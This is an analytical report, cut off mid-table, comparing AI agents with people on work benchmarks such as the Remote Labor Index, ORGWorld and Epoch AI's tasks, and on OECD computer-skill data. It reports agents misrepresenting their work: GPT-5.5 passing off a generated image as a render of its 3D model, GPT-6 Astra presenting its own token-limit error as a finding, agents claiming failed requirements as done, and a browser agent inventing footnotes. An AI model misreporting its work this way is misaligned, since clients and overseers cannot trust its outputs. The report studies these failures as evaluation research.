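One of the three projects is to redesign an apartment. The client wants three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a fixed position, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. The agent gets a scanned floor plan from the land registry, photos of the site and some extra measurements.

The list of files to deliver is long:

- at least three realistic images of each bathroom design, including one from above, with samples of the materials and the 3D model itself
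- a floor plan for each furniture layout, with the main dimensions in feet and inches, although the scanned plan is metric
- detailed plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, flooring and toilet installation for one chosen layout
- a clean digital tracing of the original floor plan, drawn to scale

The professional's result includes a neat floor plan with dimensions and a realistic picture of the new bathroom. GPT-5.5 also delivered an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model as it was supposed to. The model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have been pleased, but a builder would have had trouble working from the model.

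Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but the Center for AI Safety says a client still wouldn't accept its work as finished.

This project needs many files that agree with each other, but size alone doesn't explain why agents fail. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken the professional longer. On METR's software tasks and on OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, success falls as tasks get longer. Agents can take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a trained musician could write down quickly.

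### How far to trust the evaluators

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

Their other checks are better evidence that the launch scores were about right. They reviewed every pass themselves, and two of them re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, which would put Manus's score at about 8%.

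The evaluators also know which work is the agent's and are trained on the typical faults of AI work, whereas GDPval's graders compared unlabelled files. This probably helps the evaluators catch tricks like the fake bathroom picture, but it could also make them harsher on the agent than on a person.

Wrongly passing faulty work may matter more now. At launch, an evaluation took 11 minutes on average, compared with 109 for GDPval's graders, and evaluators were asked to stay within 20. Short evaluations were enough when the faults were obvious, but Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer, and evaluators to agree less, as agents improved. Fable 5.2 has 99 passes instead of six, and some of that work may well contain faults that a client would discover only when using it.

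Replacing the human evaluators with a model would make the scores less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opens the files in real programs, and adjusted its threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four older agents. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than double the 6.3% and 8.3% that human evaluators gave them, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center thinks the judge misses faults because, like the agents, it can't operate professional software well enough.

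Outsiders can't check much of this because only 10 of the projects are public. The other 230 are private, which protects them from ending up in training data. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page. It uses this label when it can't reach a verdict on a benchmark's quality (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### What the projects leave out

The selection of projects makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work in general. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. They also left out business writing, advertising copy, most legal work (for privacy reasons), and software that evaluators couldn't view in a browser, such as the part of a website that runs on a server. They call the resulting set of projects "highly representative" of remote knowledge work, which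 is hard to accept because they removed some of the writing and coding that agents do best.

Other exclusions favour the agents. The benchmark leaves out tutoring, project management and customer service because these require talking to clients or working in a team. A 100% automation rate would not mean agents could do every freelance job.

Even on the projects that remain, a freelancer can normally send the client a draft and ask for feedback. The launch agents were instructed not to ask questions, and evaluators judged whatever they delivered. The critic in the newer harness can flag a misplaced wall, but it has no information about the client's taste. If a client had told Fable 5 that the ring's prongs looked cheap, the next attempt might have been acceptable, much as Mollick's website improved once he explained what was wrong. The automation rate probably understates how useful agents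 are to clients who are willing to give feedback, and it provides little information about how much feedback they would have to give.

The pass-or-fail standard also gives a nearly finished ring the same score as an empty file. That is fair to a client who is paying for a finished ring, but the nearly finished one could still save hours for a jeweller who only wants a first draft. To measure smaller improvements, Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare agents' work and convert the results into Elo ratings, with the professionals' rating fixed at 1000. At launch, Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. These ratings imply that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time, although Manus passed only four more projects.

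### Specialists and everyone else

Each of the 240 projects compares the agent with a different person, chosen because they were good at that kind of work. Fields average about ten projects each, so someone who passed every project in their own field and no others would score about 4%. People in larger fields would score higher, and many designers could do some work in neighbouring fields, but almost certainly no one person could score 41.3%.

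An adult picked at random would probably score close to zero, and so would most people who use a computer every day at work. Most of them have never opened Blender or made a 3D model that a jeweller would pay for. Fable 5.2 fails most of the projects but still completes far more of them than almost anyone could. That breadth doesn't help a client choosing between the agent and a specialist, though, if the agent gets the client's own project wrong.

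As on GDPval, an agent can pass by writing code instead of using the screen. At launch, GPT-5 passed four projects from the command line and two with access to the screen, though the difference is too small to mean much. The projects include little of what average users do on a computer, such as filling in forms, managing email or finding a lost file. Each project ends when the work is delivered, whereas an employee also has to fit their work into an organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

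## Office work inside an organisation: TheAgentCompany, ORGWorld and Epoch's own tasks

Office workers rarely get complete instructions, so they have to find out what is needed, ask the right colleagues and adjust when priorities change. In ORGWorld, a test of such work from December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated workdays without missing a duty or breaking a rule, while most models completed fewer than 20%. Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That standard is for specialists, though, and neither test seems to have measured how ordinary people would do.

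### A simulated software company

*Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, counts a benchmark as organisational if it puts the agent in a workplace, or among others whose roles, decisions, information or interests matter. *TheAgentCompany*, an early example, simulates a small software company with internal websites and colleagues. Its 175 tasks are things the company's staff might do, and involve browsing, writing code, running programs and messaging colleagues. In December 2024 the best agent completed 24% of them, and by the 2025 version the best completed about 30%.

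Those agents are long out of date. The benchmark also had no human baseline, so even at the time it was hard to say whether 30% was a bad result. An employee on their first day would probably have failed some of the tasks too.

*WorkWorlds* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises TheAgentCompany for setting up a fresh environment for each task, so that a mistake in one task can't affect the next. The simulated company also has no history of past operations, and its employees don't each have their own view of the files. In a real company, someone asked to update a budget may find three versions and have to work out which is current and whether their manager is looking at the same one.

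### ORGWorld: the whole day has to go right

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated companies. Each simulation covers one nine-hour workday and includes nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook contains 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

The agent handles routine requests according to company procedures and also runs a project across several departments. Only its colleagues can complete the parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them, wait for the results and pass these on to whoever needs them next. New events arrive during the day, and some of the work has deadlines. An agent that finishes all the routine requests before contacting anyone about the project could easily run out of time.

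A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Programs check the business results, the timing and any forbidden actions. Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Three other models scored between 20% and 55.4%, and the remaining 13 scored below 20%.

With a sample of 56 days, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is roughly 57% to 80%. Chance could explain its lead over Gemini, but not its lead over the bottom 13 models. The EconoTimes headline that agents "struggle" fits most of the models, but not really the best one.

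The all-or-nothing rule makes the differences between models look larger than they would duty by duty. Suppose a day has 20 duties and an agent has the same, independent chance of completing each:

| Chance of completing each duty | Days with all 20 completed |
|---|---|
| 92% | 19% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

The number 20 is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any long list. A model that solves just under a fifth of the days may still do more than nine tenths of the work.

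Even 69.6% is too low to let an agent work alone. If all days were equally hard, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time (0.696<sup>5</sup>).

Wong had experts review the days and checked that each could be solved, but apparently didn't measure how often people solve them. A capable temp who had to learn nine systems and 29 documents on the first morning would probably miss something on many of the days. Someone who had worked at the company for a year would do much better. So Fable 5.2 may already be ahead of a newcomer, but this is a guess. The simulated colleagues are probably also easier to work with than real ones, who go on holiday, forget what they promised and get tired of questions.

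### Getting information out of colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a software development benchmark, gives more detail on how agents lose track of work. It puts coding agents in simulated engineering organisations with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments starts with a short handover note that contains only some of the requirements. The rest are spread across colleagues and workplace records, some of which contradict each other. Hidden tests then check the finished code.

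The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the changes they were supposed to make, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Xuan also ran GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving with the complete requirements from the start, to test whether models were failing because they hadn't learned all the requirements. Given the full requirements, these two passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no larger share of the assignments.

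So missing information was only part of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When agents put off a question, they often never came back to it. They also left work unfinished after finding out what was needed, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests.

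Most people will recognise this kind of failure from busy weeks at work, and it has little to do with operating software. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes something similar in tests where agents had to manage several complex tasks, each with 10 to 30 interdependent steps, in a five-hour session. The agents couldn't keep the details of several active tasks in memory at once. A benchmark that gives an agent one task at a time would not reveal this weakness.

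*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether an agent placed in one employee's workspace can find tasks without being asked. In its illustrative example, three training runs finish at an AI lab, and the lab introduces a rule that runs may be compared only if they used the same data. An attentive assistant would check, without being told, whether a planned comparison is still allowed. AutoBuddy's agents work entirely through ready-made tools, such as those for mail, chat and files, so a good result would show initiative but not skill with windows and menus.

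### Epoch AI's tasks

Simulated companies are still simplified, because their designers have to define in advance what counts as a correct day's work. Professional benchmarks have the same limitation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI and concluded that their tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's.

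Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, to get agents to do three tasks in February 2026. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and the agents failed all three. Claude Code's copy of an interactive economic model worked as a website, but its predictions were far off. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch.

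The third task was ordinary computer use. Ho publishes articles by copying them from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in the Chrome browser, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it began copying block by block. On a second try, it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

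Most office workers could at least have done the copying and pasting. Ho gave agents a 10% chance of being able to do the whole publishing task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. These forecasts may be too cautious, because Ho also expected that by the end of the year agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about a day. In its November update, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra could do so on tasks that take about a work week.

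In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger experiment, summarised in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Six models each attempted 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new hire would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good work, and chose the criteria it would use to evaluate an employee.

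Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every one of these tasks, or asked for revisions, if a person had submitted it.

The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In one design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but it put so much information into its own graphic that the result was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

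Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what models cannot yet do, but it makes the statement that "every output would be rejected or revised" less striking, because the test no longer included the one task a model could do. If the chart had counted as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%.

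On November 17, Hong reported that six models from the next generation, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also failed to meet the employee standard. Those two rank highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. They may well have come closer than their predecessors, but the standard requires everything to be right, so a model can improve a great deal and still not meet it.

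### How a token limit became a finding

The most instructive mistake came from the research design tasks. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial of other AI models before paying for a full study. For each run, it had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce (a token is a word or part of a word). Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually counts towards the limit. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no answer.

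GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Out of 100 runs, suppose that 60 give a correct answer, 18 give a wrong one and 22 give none:

- counting the missing answers as wrong: 60 / 100 = 60%
- leaving them out: 60 / 78 ≈ 77%
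- with a large enough budget: anywhere from 60% to 82%, depending on how many of the 22 would have been correct

Leaving out the 22 runs with missing answers probably makes the 77% figure too high. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so those runs are probably harder than the other 78. A low limit also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that reasons at length loses more answers than a brief one. The only way to fix this is to raise the limit and repeat the runs.

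A careful researcher would have suspected the limit on seeing so many missing answers, and could have checked in a minute whether the empty runs all stopped at the same length. GPT-6 Astra evidently had the technical skill to run the experiment, but it didn't check whether its own mistake might have caused the surprising result. Making that kind of check is a large part of what employers mean by judgment, and tasks with a known correct answer seldom test it.

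The mistake is also hard to catch from the write-up alone, which makes a plausible claim with a number attached. A reader would have to open the raw results to learn that the number described the budget. Owen and Bye (2026) give a similar warning about agents' own reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent research paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

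### What 65% of the rubric is worth

A model that scores 65% on a rubric may have done less than two thirds of the work, as with a partial score on OSWorld 2.0. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier items. For example, the models were good at suggesting promising research directions but worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The value of unfinished work also depends on whether its faults are separate or share a cause. Two reports could each meet 13 of 20 rubric items and score 65%. The first might have seven separate faults, such as a missing label and a broken link, which an editor could fix in half an hour. The second might have a fault like the token limit, which makes the data wrong, so the charts, conclusions and summary are wrong too. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment and rewrite most of the text.

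Checking and correcting an agent's work can take as much time as the agent saved, as happened when Ho tried to have Claude write an article. Ho gave two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in total, each a sentence or two long. Claude added the graphs and links it had left out, but the text still contained many small inaccuracies, the graphs had some new problems, and Ho still preferred to start again.

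Software developers have seen the same gap between work that passes a test and work they can use. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often did what it was supposed to, but the projects couldn't easily use it as it was because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. The agents in both examples are old, and newer ones would surely need fewer corrections.

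The value of an agent's work may therefore rise suddenly, after a long period in which better scores make little difference to an employer. Hong and colleagues expect this to happen task by task as models reach the standard. The basic chart fits their prediction, and it probably came first because an experienced person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable and loses very little time if it isn't. A research project of the same quality could still be much harder to delegate, because checking it takes so long. An employer who delegates a new task has no finished professional version to compare the result with, unlike the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index.

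### How much one employer's tasks can show

Epoch AI's experiment is among the most realistic tests of office work, but also one of the smallest. It has 11 tasks, so a model's average depends heavily on which ones were included. If a model's scores typically varied by 20 percentage points from task to task, the standard error of its average would be about 6 points (20/√11), and a gap of a few points between two models would be very little evidence that one is better.

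All the tasks come from a single research organisation. Accountants, receptionists and local officials do quite different work, and many of their duties are closer to ORGWorld's routine requests than to designing an experiment. Ho makes the same point about the February trial and suggests that people in many fields should run their own. Trials by a hundred employers, with a dozen tasks each, would be far more informative than any single trial, even if each employer graded differently.

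The graders knew Epoch AI's house style, which probably affected some of the scores. Another organisation might have accepted Fable 5.1's crowded graphic or even preferred it. But learning an employer's preferences is part of any job, and the model had plenty of examples. The token limit would also have been a mistake at any organisation.

More seriously, nobody seems to have graded people's work in the same way. Epoch AI's standard describes what it expects of employees, which may differ from what they deliver on a first attempt. Ho says colleagues usually give many helpful comments on a draft. Having to revise a draft doesn't mean an employee has failed at the job, but the models had no chance to revise. If graders had scored staff members' first drafts without knowing who wrote them, some would very likely have fallen short of 100%. Staff would probably still have scored above 65%. An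 employee who had been told about the token limit once would also be less likely to repeat the mistake next month.

The staff are also specialists. Few adults could plan an experiment on language models or build an interactive data tool, so **an adult picked at random** would almost certainly score well below 65% on most of these tasks. **Someone who uses a computer every day at work** might beat the models at following a house style or spotting an overcrowded graphic, but would fail at much of the research and coding. The models fell short of **paid professionals in the field**, whom the organisation chose for this work.

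## Who the humans were, and how skilled real users are

Nobody seems to have compared agents with a representative sample of computer users. The people in these evaluations were mostly computer science students or specialists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested ordinary adults between 2011 and 2018, and fewer than a third showed they could handle computer tasks with several steps across different pages or programs. Agents are therefore almost certainly better at short desktop tasks than an adult picked at random, but it is much less clear whether they are better than someone who uses a computer every day at work.

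### The groups side by side

| Evaluation | Who the people were | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the programs | A success rate of 72.4% |
| WebArena | Five computer science graduate students | A success rate of 78.2% |
| OS-Omni | People with basic software skills | Success rates of 73% to 83%, depending on the platform |
| ComponentBench | One person, who did every task twice | Times |
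| OSWorld 2.0 | Annotators who worked on the test | Estimated times |
| METR's time horizons | Professionals with about five years' experience | Times |
| GDPval | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | Finished work |
| Remote Labor Index | Experienced freelancers | Finished work |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | The institute's staff | A standard, but no score |

OS-Omni's participants come closest to ordinary users, but they have basic software skills that many adults lack. The professionals and freelancers are even less typical, since the researchers wanted people who were good at the work.

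In the three tests that report success rates, people completed between 72% and 83% of the tasks. These figures don't establish a human level of about 75% for computer use, because the tasks differ. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that a success rate means little unless one knows how hard the tasks were. The same students could have scored 95% on an easier set and 30% on a harder one.

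### What went wrong with human scores in language tests

Researchers had a similar argument about language tests a few years ago. By 2023, the best systems scored higher than people on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and many people called this superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from and found that the comparison was unfair in several ways.

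The systems took the whole test, while people answered only a sample of the questions in most tasks, often 100. With 100 questions, a human score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, which is wide enough to hide or create a small lead.

Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and some researchers didn't report it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made people less careful. A system doesn't get bored, so its lead over badly paid people may be partly due to their boredom.

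Human scores were also calculated differently from task to task. One task used the average of individual scores, while others used a majority vote among several people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time.

Finally, some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the official answer is yes. A system trained on similar questions can learn patterns in such mistakes, but a person who reads the passage carefully will be marked wrong.

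The systems that beat people were also trained specifically for these tests. ChatGPT was far more useful in general, but it did worse than people on the SuperGLUE tasks for which Declerck and colleagues report its results.

Most of these problems also occur in some form in computer-use tests. For example, some checkers are faulty, and the students and today's agents attempted different versions of OSWorld. Nobody seems to have tested whether better pay or a bonus for each success would have raised the students' score.

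*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a position paper by Wei and colleagues (2025) that documents the same weaknesses in human baselines across AI evaluation: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues call for more rigour and transparency, and provide recommendations and a reporting checklist.

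Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report who the human participants were and what resources they could use during the test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. Such an explanation would improve both OSWorld 2.0 and ORGWorld.

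*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) lists a stated level of human performance among 46 good practices for benchmarks. It checked 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results. A human score without a confidence interval can be worse than no score, because readers tend to treat it as an exact pass mark for models.

### What ordinary adults can do with a computer

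The best evidence on ordinary users comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65. According to the OECD's *Skills Matter*, 39 countries and economies took part in three rounds between 2011 and 2018. One part covered "problem solving in technology-rich environments", which meant using e-mail, websites and spreadsheets to complete tasks.

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains the scoring. Both people and tasks have a place on a 500-point scale, and a person has a 67% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals their own score. The OECD divides the scale into four levels:

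- **Below Level 1** (under 241 points): tasks that use a single function, with a clearly stated goal and few steps.
- **Level 1** (241 to 290): tasks in familiar programs such as e-mail, with little or no navigation.
- **Level 2** (291 to 340): tasks with several steps across pages and programs, sometimes with an unfamiliar online form or an unexpected obstacle.
- **Level 3** (341 and above): tasks that also require tools such as sorting, and often a good deal of inference. The person may have to work out what counts as success.

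The next table combines these levels with the shares from the World Economic Forum's *The four levels of computer skills* (2017). The examples come from the OECD's list of tasks, except deleting an e-mail, which comes from a Lifehacker article on the survey.

| Level | Share of adults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No score | about 26% | Did not take the computer test |
| Below Level 1 | 14.2% | Delete an e-mail |
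| Level 1 | 28.7% | Sort replies to a party invitation into existing folders |
| Level 2 | 25.7% | Return a lamp to an online shop, using its website, an e-mail and a form |
| Level 3 | 5% | Schedule meeting rooms from several e-mails, resolve a conflict and report the outcome |

The World Economic Forum gives sorting e-mails into folders as an example of what people below Level 1 can do. The OECD rates this task's difficulty at 286, near the top of Level 1, so people in that group can do even less than the Forum's summary suggests.

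The people without a score matter a lot for any average. The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* puts them at 26% of adults, made up of 16% who lacked the ability to use a computer and 10% who lacked the willingness. Some had never used a computer, some failed a short check of basic skills such as using a mouse, and some asked for the paper version of the survey. The OECD considered estimating scores for those who chose paper, but decided against it because they looked more like people without computer skills than like those who took the test.

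The OECD also publishes the chance that a person with a given score completes a task at each level. With one typical score for each group (215, 265, 315 and 365 points), and everyone without a score counted as failing, the success rate of an average adult on Level 2 tasks works out roughly as follows:

- below Level 1: 14.2% × 0.05 = 0.7 points
- Level 1: 28.7% × 0.19 = 5.5 points
- Level 2: 25.7% × 0.56 = 14.4 points
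- Level 3: 5% × 0.88 = 4.4 points
- total: about 25%

The same calculation gives about 40% for Level 1 tasks and 12% for Level 3 tasks. If the 10% who were unwilling had done as well as the people who took the test, the three figures would be 45%, 28% and 14%.

Many OSWorld tasks look at least as hard as Level 2, since they require finding commands in an unfamiliar program. The 25% figure therefore suggests that an adult picked at random would score far below the students' 72% on OSWorld, and that the best agents would lead such a person by much more than the 14 points by which they lead the students. It isn't a forecast of adults' OSWorld score, because the two tests share no tasks.

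How skilled the average adult is depends heavily on the age range and the country. More than 40% of adults aged 25 to 34 reached Level 2 or 3, compared with about 10% of those aged 55 to 65. The OECD's *Adults, Computers and Problem Solving* reports that about 40% of adults reached those levels in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, but only about 20% in Ireland, Poland and Slovakia. The survey left out everyone over 65, who would very likely have lowered the average.

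Even among workers who often deal with complex problems, only 45% reached Level 2 or 3, compared with 28% of those who do so less than once a month or never. Workers who often deal with complex problems aren't the same group as people who use a computer every day, but the figures are a reason not to assume that any office worker could easily complete the lamp-return task.

All of this data is fairly old. The first round took place in 2011 and 2012, and many people have used computers much more since then. Older adults with little experience have also aged out of the 16-to-65 group. But people who do everything on a phone may get little practice with folders and spreadsheets.

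The OECD's next round didn't repeat the computer test, so it doesn't settle the matter. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* covers the three skills in its title. On average across the 31 participating countries and economies, 18% of adults lacked even basic proficiency in any of them, according to lifelong-learning.lu (2025). That figure can't be converted into a level of computer skill.

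### Experienced users lose time too

People who use computers all day also run into trouble. In *Frustration*, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023) asked 234 people to use their own computers normally for an hour, log every frustrating episode, and estimate how much time they lost to it. On average, they lost between 11% and 20% of the hour.

The range is wide because some participants struggled to set the form's hours field to zero. Thirty-three reports gave a loss of more than an hour, which is impossible in a one-hour session. Hertzum and Hornbæk got the lower figure by ignoring the hours in those reports, and the upper one by counting each report as a one-hour loss.

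About 37% of participants had no frustrating episodes, and most of the others had one. Participants couldn't resolve 26% of the episodes, which left 48 unresolved problems in 234 hours of use, or about one every five hours. They said that 84% of the episodes had happened before, counting only those for which they answered that question.

Earlier studies had found far larger losses, of 44% to 50%. Computers may have improved since then. One of those studies also required participants to report at least three frustrating experiences, which could easily have inflated its result.

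Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants weren't ordinary users either. They signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their average age was 28.6, two thirds were men, and the median participant used a computer for six to eight hours a day. Time lost showed no clear relationship with how experienced they considered themselves, but nearly all of them were experienced, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

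The study gives a reason not to expect perfection from people, but its figures can't be turned into a success rate, because a person who waits two minutes for a frozen program and then finishes the job has lost time but hasn't failed. About a third of the episodes involved a computer that was slow, froze or crashed, which has little to do with the user's skill. People and agents mostly avoid such problems in benchmarks, because tasks usually start on a freshly prepared machine.

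### Scores on a scale for the whole world

One way around the choice of comparison group would be to compare AI with everyone. Romero and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty of a task by the share of the world's population that could do it. They define the level of a task as

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *p* is that share and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in 10 could do is at level 1, and a task that one in 1,000 could do is at level 3. There are separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, so the result is a profile instead of a single verdict.

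Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate *p* from existing test results. One example is a question from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, about calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. Only 19% of the students got it right. They give the model the question, this success rate and a description of the students. The model estimates what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, health and how much people forget after they leave school.

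To see whether models can do this, Romero and colleagues gave them the results of one group of test-takers, such as the younger ones or those from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The results depended heavily on the test:

| | ICAR (short reasoning puzzles) | TIMSS (school maths and science) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models' estimates | 3 to 4 points | 12 to 16 points |
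| Correlation of the estimates with the true rates | 0.92 to 0.98 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Correlation if the group's own rates are left unchanged | about 0.95 | about 0.83 |

On the reasoning puzzles, the group's unadjusted results were off by 6.8 points, and the models roughly halved that error. On the school questions, the models' estimates tracked the true rates less well than the unadjusted results did.

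Estimating the success rate of the whole world also requires much more extrapolation than estimating the rate for everyone who took the same test. About three quarters of the people in the main ICAR sample lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. The estimate can't be checked because nobody has measured the true figure for the world population. Romero and colleagues found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the models have Western biases.

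The difficulty levels don't always work as intended either. A language model assigned each question a level using a written guide. For some abilities, such as attention, people's success rate fell much faster from one level to the next than the guide assumed. Comprehension questions labelled as harder were barely harder for people.

For computer use, the approach is still far from practical. Romero and colleagues used only questions that people can answer from text alone, none of which involves operating software. A logarithmic scale is also coarse for ordinary users. With a base of 10, a task that 75% of people can do is at level 0.12 and one that 25% can do is at 0.60. Everything from opening a program to a task that nine in ten people fail would fit between levels 0 and 1.

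Burden also warns that a human test can be valid for people but not for AI. A person who can schedule meeting rooms from a set of e-mails can almost certainly also close a drifting advertisement like the one in OSWorld 2.0, but an agent may not be able to. We could therefore infer less about an agent's other abilities from a Level 3 rating on the OECD's scale than we could about a person's.

### The same score, above one average and below another

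Suppose an agent completes 60% of a set of everyday computer tasks. The following figures for people are invented:

| Group | Share of adults | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a computer every day at work | 35% | 75% |
| Use one now and then | 40% | 45% |
| Rarely or never use one | 25% | 10% |

The average for all adults is 0.35 × 75 + 0.40 × 45 + 0.25 × 10 ≈ 47%. The agent is 13 points above the average adult and 15 points below the average daily user. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agent uses a computer better than the average person, even though the agent does worse than office staff who use one every day.

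The agent's lead also depends on which adults the average includes. In a population where 15% use a computer every day at work, 35% use one now and then and 50% rarely or never do, the average human score would be 32%, and the same agent's lead would grow from 13 points to 28.

The usual objection to comparing agents with all adults is that the bar is too low. If a quarter of adults can't or won't use a computer, a program can beat many people just by being able to open a spreadsheet. Employers don't pick office staff at random from the population, so they learn little from such a result. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is more extreme for the world population, which includes babies and people with cognitive decline and so may be easier for AI to match than a group of healthy, educated adults.

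Comparing agents with experts avoids this problem, but an expert's result depends largely on knowing the field. It is the right comparison for a client who would otherwise hire the expert, but a poor guide to whether agents use a computer as well as an average person.

Daily users working in programs they know are probably the most useful comparison for judging whether agents match the average person. There are many of them, and their work is what companies most often hope to hand over to agents. They are largely missing from the table of human groups at the start of this section.

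The comparison with all adults is still useful because it identifies people an agent could help. Someone who can't return a lamp online might welcome an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. But they would also have more trouble than a daily user noticing when it filled in the form incorrectly.

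## Why the evaluations disagree, and what a fair test would need

Claude Fable 5 completes 86% of the tasks on OSWorld but only 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters, though strict scoring clearly explains a good part of the gap. None of them can show whether agents match the average person, because none includes a random sample of computer users. A fair test would need about 1,000 independent attempts by people and as many by agents, which is affordable for short tasks.

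### One model on four tests

The table shows Fable 5's results along with the five differences most likely to explain them.

| Test | Completed in full | Time for a person | Context the agent must find | Standard | Skill | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 86.0% | About 2 minutes | Little | Correct final state | Basic | Scripts |
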